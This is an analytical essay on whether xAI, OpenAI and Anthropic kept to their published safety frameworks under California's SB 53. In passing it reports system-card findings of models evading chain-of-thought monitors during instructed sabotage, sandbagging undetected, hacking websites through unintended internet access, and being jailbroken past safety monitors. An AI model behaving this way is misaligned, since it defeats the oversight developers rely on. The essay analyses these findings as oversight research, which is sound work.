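xAI's training also makes the MASK scores harder to interpret. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be honest, and it penalised bad behaviour in Grok 4.20, partly in environments designed to provoke it. Developers should train for honesty, but the closer the training is to MASK's questions, the weaker a good score is as evidence that the model is honest elsewhere. xAI does not say how close its training was. It does acknowledge in its framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

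A broader objection in the critical post is that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This may well be true, but it concerns whether the framework is adequate rather than whether xAI follows it.

Test conditions also matter for the framework's other numerical limit, which required xAI's models to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. According to the Grok 4.1 card, the filter that blocks such questions missed 3% of those on biology. It missed 20% when the tester added a prompt injection, which is text designed to subvert the system's instructions. The framework does not specify whether the limit applies under attack. The model may also refuse some questions that the filter misses, so its answer rates could be lower than these figures.

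### How the limit disappeared

xAI kept the MASK limit word for word in its version of 30 December 2025, in which xAI also states that the framework complies with SB 53. The law's duty of adherence took effect two days later, so for the next six months a score of 50% or more could have been a legal problem for xAI as well as an embarrassing one. The Grok 4.20 card appeared during this period. Its 27% is comfortably below the limit if the modified test counts as MASK, but the card contains nothing with which to check the multi-agent mode.

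xAI (2026) dropped the MASK limit in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 and set no numerical threshold in its place. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that xAI published no changelog with this or any earlier revision.

The new framework is firmer in some ways. xAI now calls its evaluations "a precondition for release" and says it will proceed only if it determines the risks to be acceptable, with a margin of security. But xAI makes the final decision itself, based on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework refers to risk tiers without defining them. The EU's Code of Practice, which xAI cites for its terminology, requires signatories to set measurable tiers, so xAI may have defined them in documents it does not publish.

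There is a decent case for replacing the limit, because a decision that draws on several tests and considers their reliability should be better than a 50% pass mark on one of them. But such a decision is much harder for outsiders to check. xAI had judged Grok Code Fast 1's risk to be low when it released the model, and that judgment might be enough under the new text. xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, still published a MASK result for Grok 4.6 in August 2026, but no score on that test would by itself violate the current framework.

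## GPT-5.3-Codex: a system card checked against the framework's wording

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appears to require safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) when staff use such a model widely inside the company. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards did not meet that standard, but argued that the framework was never meant to require them for this model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California law.

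As with Grok Code Fast 1, the most damaging evidence came from the developer. But xAI had exceeded a numerical limit, whereas OpenAI's requirement is a line of text in a table, and the two sides disagree about what it means.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025, covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels in three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also studies five "Research Categories", which have no such levels. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

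Before a major release, OpenAI promises to go through four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent it. The group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
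4. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

The Safety Advisory Group has little independent power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reject its advice, and can make decisions without it. The group's approval shows that OpenAI followed its own process, but it is not an outside check.

OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each Tracked Category, its reasons for deploying the model and, for a High model, information about the safeguards. Outsiders can check a system card against this list. However, the promise to publish evaluations does not mention the Research Categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post written when this version came out, pointed out the gap and warned that long-range autonomy "may be the crucial capability" for triggering safeguards against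 misalignment. The dispute ten months later was about that capability.

### Three tests and a precautionary High

OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past attacks of this severity required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI has one test for each skill.

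| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles | About equal | About equal |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications without a description of the flaw | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI considers this necessary for High but not sufficient, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for instance, lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. OpenAI therefore says only that it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model reached High. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, otherwise critical of this release, praises the decision in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*: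 "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High."

A reader can check some of this from the card. The scenario table adds up to the 80% pass rate that OpenAI reports. But OpenAI writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve the Leaked Token scenario, while the table credits GPT-5.2-Codex instead. The overall pass rates agree with the table, so this small mistake is probably in the sentence.

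The claim that the model passed every threshold is harder to check, because OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds for these tests. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High, and it uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. If it was referring to the CVE-Bench score, the pass mark is between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between the two models is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. The improvement on the Cyber Range is more convincing, though a model passes a scenario there if it succeeds once in 16 attempts.

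### The safeguards OpenAI did not apply

For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the framework has four requirements:

- security controls, which protect the model from theft, among other things
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment
- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment
- contributions to better cyberdefence.

The third is there because a model that is good at hacking might bypass the restricted environment it runs in or OpenAI's monitoring. This danger begins when staff start using the model, even if OpenAI never releases it to the public.

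Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, says the Midas Project complained that OpenAI failed to apply these safeguards before deployment. But the requirement concerns internal use, which began before the release. According to an OpenAI post that Mowshowitz quotes, the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its own training. If OpenAI broke this rule, it may already have done so by 5 February. The framework does not define "large-scale", so OpenAI could have argued that its internal use was too small to count. It did not, and it describes its monitoring system for internal Codex use as "large-scale".

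OpenAI says in the card's introduction that it is "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher points out that the qualification comes only on page 29. There, OpenAI explains that it monitors its staff's use of Codex asynchronously, reviewing a model's actions only after it is too late to stop them. It concedes that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The admission is surprisingly frank, because the framework's appendix lists asynchronous monitoring as a possible safeguard, and OpenAI could have tried to argue that it was enough.

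Instead, OpenAI argues that it didn't need these safeguards. It says it "recently realized" that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every large internal deployment of a High model requires them. It says it meant that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy.

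### "In conjunction with"

The framework uses these words to describe the risk, but not in the requirement. According to the risk column of its table, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to manage all other risks. The next column lists what OpenAI must do, and its requirement for safeguards against misalignment does not mention autonomy.

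The Midas Project reads the second column literally and concludes that OpenAI owed the safeguards because it treated the model as High. OpenAI reads the condition in the first column as applying to the second as well. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", Nolan reports. Mowshowitz agrees ("This was not ambiguous") and believes OpenAI violated its framework. According to Mowshowitz, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found OpenAI's explanations unconvincing. Gallagher reports that Adler, too, concluded that the language was clear.

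The layout of the table supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put its conditions in the second column, where it limited the safeguards against misuse to "external deployment" and those against misalignment to "large-scale internal deployment". It could have added a condition about autonomy there too. The first column gives a reason for the rule, and a rule can apply even when its reason doesn't. Suppose a workshop's safety manual says that loose cables, in conjunction with a wet floor, can electrocute someone, and then tells staff to tape down loose cables. An electrician who leaves a cable loose because the floor is dry has still broken the rule.

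The framework's appendix supports OpenAI's reading even less. It lists claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". As evidence for this claim, it suggests evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. Under the appendix, then, a lack of autonomy is one way to *meet* the requirement, and OpenAI would have to establish it in a Safeguards Report. If OpenAI's reading were correct, a model without this autonomy would never face the requirement, and the claim would be largely useless for cybersecurity.

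OpenAI's reading also has some support in the text. Under the framework, staff are to work out how a severe harm could happen in a particular deployment and then choose safeguards that address it. If the harm requires autonomy and the model has none, there is arguably nothing to address. The column of requirements is also headed "guidelines". In the separate table of Research Categories, the entry for long-range autonomy includes a proposal to require a misalignment report for a model with High abilities in any Tracked Category. This proposal would be odd if every model that was High in cybersecurity already needed safeguards against misalignment, though it would still matter for biology and chemistry.

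*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* provides the best evidence that the ambiguity is real. The post says that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment, but a footnote says "it's not clear" whether they would apply to a model without long-range autonomy. The author was unlikely to be making excuses for OpenAI, since the post calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and was written long before there was any breach.

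The Midas Project's reading is better, mainly because of the appendix, but Calvin and Mowshowitz go too far when they deny any ambiguity. If OpenAI had always intended the narrower meaning, it would have had good reason to develop a test for long-range autonomy, since the test would decide when a requirement applied. Ten months after publishing the framework, it still had no robust test. This is only modest evidence against OpenAI's account, because companies also fall behind on research they intend to do.

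OpenAI could also have resolved the question earlier. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published in November 2025, already stated that the company expected models to reach High in cybersecurity in the near future. OpenAI then had more than two months to amend one line of its framework. The Midas Project argues that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

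OpenAI did not argue that a model it treated as High out of caution was exempt from some High safeguards, though this might have been a simpler defence. The framework imposes safeguards on models that "reach" High, and OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. But the argument would fit poorly with OpenAI's own developer documentation. *Cyber Safety* says the company is treating the model as High under the framework, "which requires additional safeguards".

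### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defense still depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI admits in the card that it lacks "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability.

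OpenAI names one proxy, TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, but gives no score in the card. Mowshowitz reports a score of 77.3% from the launch materials, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI gives no threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell what score would have counted as autonomy.

The other public evidence points both ways:

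| Evidence that the model lacked it | Evidence that it may have had it |
|---|---|
| It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. | OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". |
| It failed three of OpenAI's own Cyber Range scenarios, including one that required it to evade active defences. | The US government's AI testing centre saw it reach new findings after tens of hours of analysis. |
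| OpenAI's monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment, which is relevant to the risk though not to the ability. | OpenAI advertised that it had improved computer games "autonomously over millions of tokens" (a token is a short piece of text). |

Irregular's result is the strongest because it tests something close to the framework's definition. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex often made partial progress but "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages". Irregular considered the model similar to its predecessors overall. The claim about games in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* shows persistence on a task where mistakes matter little and someone has supplied the goal and the generic follow-up prompts, which is much easier than attacking a defended network.

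The Midas Project argues that an earlier OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, but this argument has a similar weakness. The most autonomous model available may still be unable to run a cyberattack alone. But OpenAI needed to show that GPT-5.3-Codex *lacked* an ability, which is hard to do with proxies. When Apollo Research told the model to sabotage AI research in tests, it scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo notes in the card that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. Apollo's tasks were short and explicitly asked for sabotage, so they don't show that the model would succeed under realistic monitoring.

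Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI was inconsistent because it treated the model as High in cybersecurity when it could not rule that level out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy despite being unable to measure it properly. The framework has no High level for long-range autonomy and does not oblige OpenAI to treat every uncertain ability as present. But OpenAI gave no reason for being cautious about cybersecurity and not autonomy, even though its case for omitting a safeguard depended on the model lacking autonomy.

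The model probably lacked long-range autonomy in the framework's demanding sense, but OpenAI's public evidence for this is weaker than the framework's appendix suggests it should be.

### Has California acted?

California does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The lawsuit Bonta filed in November concerns the Hugging Face hack and was brought under other laws. OpenAI has said it is "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

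If the state brought a case, the law's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it complied. But a court that agreed with the Midas Project's reading could still find that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework. The court would also have to decide which document binds OpenAI, because the company now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

The note in the card may also have triggered SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework. OpenAI calls the note a clarification, so in its view there was no change to publish. But if the Midas Project's reading is right, the note removed a requirement from a class of models, and announcing that near the end of a system card is a poor substitute for amending the framework.

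The question also affects later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published 28 days after the Codex card, describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. If the requirement doesn't depend on autonomy, it would also apply to large-scale internal use of that model. Fortune (2026), in an article on OpenAI's rogue models, reports that in July, after the Hugging Face hack, critics went further and argued that OpenAI's models had reached Critical.

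Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but he sees a drawback in enforcing it here, because a penalty would punish the company for making a good commitment and for being honest about not meeting it. He also doubts that fines of a few million dollars would deter anyone, and says he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid them.

### What a system card can show

The Codex card is good evidence of how OpenAI classified the model, which tests it reports having run, and where it admits to an exception. The admission is the most reliable part because a company has little reason to invent a shortfall in its own safeguards. OpenAI also discloses smaller gaps, such as skipping six of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges because of infrastructure problems.

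A card is much weaker evidence about tests the developer doesn't mention. A reader can notice that a card lacks a TerminalBench score, but can't tell whether OpenAI ran another test, got an unfavourable result and left it out. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI is "silently ignoring" many issues, and contrasts the card's 33 pages with the 212 that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. Page counts are a crude measure, and a model built only for coding may need fewer tests.

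It is also hard to tell from the card in what order OpenAI made its decisions. "Recently" could mean that OpenAI noticed the ambiguity in December, while planning its safeguards, or in the last days before release, when it found that it did not have them. The later date would look much more like an excuse. The Safety Advisory Group's judgement about autonomy is not in the card. It appeared five days later in the statement to Fortune, without a date, so the group may have reached it before staff began using the model widely or long afterwards. Dated minutes of the group's meetings would settle this, and OpenAI already promises in its framework to document the group's decisions internally.

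Finally, a description of a safeguard is not evidence that it works. To its credit, OpenAI published test results for its safeguards against misuse, but the results are not very reassuring. One of the main safeguards is an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the answers that it should have caught. Hired testers also spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that work across many different requests. They found six complete ones and 14 partial ones.

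OpenAI concluded that these were not a reason to delay the release, partly because bypassing the monitor took so much effort. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a universal single-message jailbreak. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. The hired testers had also worked with earlier models, most recently GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thinks testing GPT-5.3-Codex instead would probably not change the results much, but the card reports no repeat of that campaign on the newer model.

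## OpenAI's missing risk tiers: what an omission shows

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into numbered risk tiers. It then released three system cards that gave no tiers, and in September the Midas Project accused it of breaking California law. Critics in the Codex dispute could quote OpenAI's own admission, but this time their only evidence was the missing tiers. The case therefore depends on whether OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers or only to use them.

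### The complaint

The new document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53 and as its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. It covers four kinds of risk:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN)
- harmful manipulation, such as election interference
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

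Forlini (2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September don't mention the tiers. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argues that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

The three cards describe only two generations of models, because the three models OpenAI previewed in June (Sol, Terra and Luna) were the same ones it released more widely in July. OpenAI gave the preview to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The charge over the preview may also be weaker, because access given mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under SB 53.

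OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new framework explains how its practices align with regulation. OpenAI (2026) had used almost the same words when it announced the new framework in May, so it didn't invent this defence after the complaint. But the defence doesn't answer Johnston's point, because any promise OpenAI made in the document it wrote for SB 53 still applies even if it treats another document as the foundation of its approach.

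But Forlini overstates what OpenAI promised. She writes that the company will assign each model a tier in all four categories and has committed to different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing beforehand. It also doesn't attach particular safeguards to any tier, and says only that it will tailor its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment.

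### What OpenAI promised to publish

The framework contains three relevant commitments:

- **Testing.** Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier.
- **Using the tiers.** OpenAI estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
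- **Publishing.** OpenAI documents the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report. When a model launches, it also publishes "details of these assessments" in a system card or elsewhere.

The last commitment covers details of the assessments and doesn't mention tiers. OpenAI could publish a card with test results but no tier and still have published details of the assessments.

Critics have a better argument from the sentence about the Model Report, though California could lose if it took that argument to court. OpenAI writes that SB 53 calls this document a transparency report, and the law requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. A tier is arguably the most important result, since the tests are run to determine it. But a summary can report results without stating a tier, especially when the developer has promised to state one only where practicable.

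The omission is therefore probably not a breach in itself. It is a clue about whether OpenAI used the tiers at all.

### Four explanations

A tier can be missing because OpenAI never assigned one, assigned one but kept it private, or published the same judgement under another name, or because its framework didn't require one. The most likely explanation varies by risk.

| Risk | Tiers in the framework | What OpenAI published | Likeliest explanation |
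|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High for GPT-5.6, Critical for Astra | Published under another name |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Three, shared with nuclear and radiological weapons | High for GPT-5.6 | Published under another name |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier | Not required |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Many test results, but no tier | Not assigned, or assigned and kept private |

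For the first two risks, cyber offence and CBRN, OpenAI largely copied the tiers from its Preparedness Framework. The Tier 2 wording closely follows the framework's wording for the High levels in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

A Tier 3 model in cyber offence can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes the Critical rating in nearly the same terms. Anyone with both frameworks can match High to Tier 2 and Critical to Tier 3.

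Forlini's claim that the cards have no section corresponding to any of the four categories is true of the headings at most. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has about 11 pages on cybersecurity and another 11 on biology and chemistry. The omission hid very little, though OpenAI could have avoided this part of the dispute with one sentence saying which rating corresponds to which tier.

### Loss of control

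The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control. It has levels for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI counts as one source of this risk, and GPT-5.6 did not reach High in that category. The GPT-5.6 card also contains updates on undermining safeguards and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Both are Research Categories, which have no levels.

The new framework describes the three tiers roughly as follows:

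1. The model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to.
2. The model is about as good as an expert at long, complex tasks. It can also reliably avoid detection by a variety of methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).
3. The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control.

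The Midas Project says OpenAI has not published the loss-of-control assessment its framework requires. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on alignment and on how well monitors can detect misbehaviour. Much of this is evidence about loss of control, and some of it is unfavourable to OpenAI.

In one test, OpenAI gave Astra instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control what it writes in its chain of thought may also be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. When testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this.

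OpenAI also told Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's services while doing an ordinary coding task. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its chain of thought. It almost never evaded a highly sensitive monitor that could also see its actions, though it sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages OpenAI's security team.

Astra's ability to deceive seems to exceed Tier 1. Whether it belongs in Tier 2 depends mainly on the word "reliably", and the sabotage test suggests that Astra does not yet evade detection reliably. However, OpenAI says in the framework that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. If OpenAI took the same approach here, it would have to consider Tier 2 seriously.

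A published tier for loss of control would therefore have shown how OpenAI weighed conflicting evidence, whereas a tier for cyber offence would have repeated a rating that readers already had.

OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason not to assign a risk tier. It calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement, and it uses tiers only where practicable. But it also says, without those qualifications, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. The Attorney General could reasonably ask to see that estimate, whether or not it includes a tier.

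### How much the silence should count

Suppose, using made-up numbers for illustration, that a reader thinks before opening the cards that there is an 80% chance OpenAI assigned loss-of-control tiers. If it did, the reader sees a 50% chance that the cards would omit them, since OpenAI never clearly promised to publish them. If it didn't, the reader sees a 95% chance that the cards wouldn't mention tiers, not quite 100%, because a company might occasionally state that it had assigned none.

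Out of 100 companies in this position, 80 would assign tiers and 40 of those would keep quiet. The other 20 would not assign tiers, and 19 of them would keep quiet. So the chance that a silent company had assigned tiers is

(0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.40 / 0.59 ≈ 68%.

The silence is 1.9 times as likely if OpenAI assigned no tiers as if it did. That lowers the reader's estimated probability that the tiers exist from 80% to 68%.

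The result depends heavily on what OpenAI promised. If it had clearly promised to publish its tiers, the chance that it would leave out tiers it had assigned might be only 5%. Given the omission, the chance that it had assigned tiers would then fall to 17%, and the omission would also break the promise. If OpenAI had a firm policy of never publishing tiers, the omission would be almost no evidence of whether it had assigned them.

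OpenAI probably decided once how to format its cards and followed that decision each time, so the second and third omissions add little evidence to the first. Counting the three cards as separate pieces of evidence would lower the estimate too far, to 37%.

OpenAI's response to the complaint is more informative. If it had already assigned the tiers, it could have largely ended the argument by publishing them. In the statement Forlini quotes, OpenAI explains how the two frameworks relate but doesn't say whether anyone assigned a tier. It then updated the Astra card on 22 and 29 September, and neither change log entry mentions tiers. This should lower the estimate only a little further, because lawyers often advise a company accused of breaking the law to say as little as possible.

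OpenAI has also promised to reassess the framework at least every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect, so the first assessment is due around the start of 2027. If OpenAI then removes the loss-of-control tiers, that would suggest they were never much use to the company.

### Does silence mean bad news?

If OpenAI did assign a tier, it may have kept the tier private because it was unflattering. An argument that economists call unravelling supports this suspicion. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

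Suppose four companies have each measured how risky their model is. Their scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the riskiest. Customers know that each company has one of these scores, but not which one. A company may stay silent but can't lie. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model has the average score of 2.5.

1. The companies with scores of 1 and 2 look safer if they publish, so they do.
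2. Customers now know that a silent company has a 3 or a 4, and assume 3.5. The company with a 3 therefore publishes too.
3. Only the company with a 4 is still silent, and its silence gives it away.

If this always worked, disclosure laws would be needed only to punish lying. It fails under several conditions, most of which apply to OpenAI.

Publishing a score may harm a company. Suppose the harm is equal to looking 0.6 points riskier. The companies that score 1 and 2 still publish, but the company that scores 3 doesn't, because publishing would make it look only half a point safer than being grouped with the company that scores 4. Customers then can't tell those two companies apart. OpenAI could easily print a tier, but doing so would give critics and the Attorney General a definite claim to test. It would also be publishing a rating on a scale that it expects to change substantially.

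Customers may not know whether a company has measured its risk. If some companies never did, they have no score to publish, and the company with a 4 can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Outsiders likewise don't know whether OpenAI ever assigned a loss-of-control tier. The more plausible it is that OpenAI never did, the less they can infer from its silence about what the tier would have been.

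A company may also omit a risk tier for legal or security reasons unrelated to whether the news is good. Security is a poor explanation here, because a number from one to three would not help an attacker and OpenAI had already announced that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Legal caution is more plausible, since a lawyer might prefer that OpenAI make no statement the law doesn't clearly require.

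Finally, the argument assumes that customers notice the omission and draw the right conclusion. Few ChatGPT users know the tiers exist, so OpenAI would gain little from publishing even a good one.

OpenAI's other disclosures also suggest that it wasn't hiding a bad tier. On the first page of the short safety overview published with Astra, OpenAI says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions. A company trying to conceal a bad result on loss of control would be very unlikely to disclose this so prominently. More likely, OpenAI treats the Preparedness Framework as its working document, and either never assigned loss-of-control tiers or saw them as paperwork for regulators.

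### What candour cost Anthropic

Anthropic took a very different approach in its August 2026 Risk Report, which runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the company for volunteering so much that was new, though he calls some of it "rather alarming". Among other things, Anthropic disclosed that:

- it had exposed its models' chains of thought to grading pressure during training, which risks teaching a model to hide its reasoning
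- it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run
- it had let unmonitored agents run without restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources
- it had an unreleased model, for internal use only, that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model.

Anthropic also reached an overall judgement about misalignment, which a loss-of-control tier would have provided for OpenAI. It rated the risk as low and set out its reasons in numbered claims. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of the others fail too.

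This gave critics specific claims to assess. Mowshowitz goes through them one by one, accepting some and rejecting others. For example, Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that it would mitigate the harm from widespread misalignment it didn't know about. Mowshowitz replies that a company is unlikely to have mitigated a problem it failed to detect. He also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. He points out that in one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked three real websites, and the company noticed only when it reviewed old tests after the trouble at OpenAI.

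Mowshowitz came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic after it admitted to a series of mistakes, because he had already assumed that it made mistakes at least as bad as these and had not expected it to reveal them all. Simply counting criticisms would make Anthropic look much worse than OpenAI, which had left out a label.

When a company admits a mistake, readers should think less of the company only if the mistake is worse than what they already assumed. They should also revise their assumptions about other companies, since some of them have probably made similar mistakes without saying so.

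Most readers are less careful, and companies know this. Within a week of OpenAI's admission in the Codex card, the Midas Project had accused it of breaking the law. The accusation had merit, but a company has a reason to disclose less next time if it sees that candid companies are accused while silent ones are only questioned. Critics can reduce this incentive by pressing silent companies at least as hard as candid ones. Anthropic's report makes that easier because it shows that a developer can publish an overall judgement about misalignment while the science is unsettled.

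Candour is also limited as evidence. Mowshowitz's favourable verdict depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders can't check. He finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving government the power to verify it. Verification could be simple for missing tiers. California could require each system card to list every risk in the developer's framework with either its tier or the words "not assigned" and a reason. OpenAI could still decide that assigning a loss-of-control tier was impracticable, but it would have to say so, and leaving the entry blank would be a violation.

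## Anthropic's revised policy: what changelogs leave out

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and conduct that broke one version may comply with the next. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in version 1.0. Version 2.0, which it published the same day, extended the interval to six months, so the same evaluations would have been on time under the new policy.

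It is sometimes hard to tell when a promise ended. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, although it had specified some of the abilities that would require more than ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

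But Anthropic's changelog entry for October 2024 doesn't mention dropping this promise. The first entry to mention it is from 31 March 2025. The promise may have lapsed in October, in which case Anthropic recorded the change more than five months late. Or it may have lapsed in March, when Anthropic could already have been training Opus 4.

### The security change of May 2025

ASL-3 covers both misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without safeguards. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which amended a footnote about the thieves its security has to stop. The only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from this group were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment, which Anthropic called "a minor revision", excluded all state-compromised insiders,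 and "sophisticated" insiders too.

Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first deployment under the new standard, which it documents in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The next day, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), the AI safety researcher accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. He pointed out that "sophisticated" insiders include any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", and that outsiders don't know how many employees have that access.

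Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog. It thinks a biological attack would more likely involve a widely usable jailbreak than stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. The second reason depends on the number Greenblatt asked about, which Anthropic did not give.

"Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic listed the change in its version history, explained it in the changelog and published a redline, a copy of the policy with every insertion and deletion marked. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. A company about to apply a standard for the first time has to work out whom it covers, so it might well amend the wording then even if it could have met the old version. To tell whether Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard, an outsider would need to know whether its controls on 13 May satisfied the old footnote.

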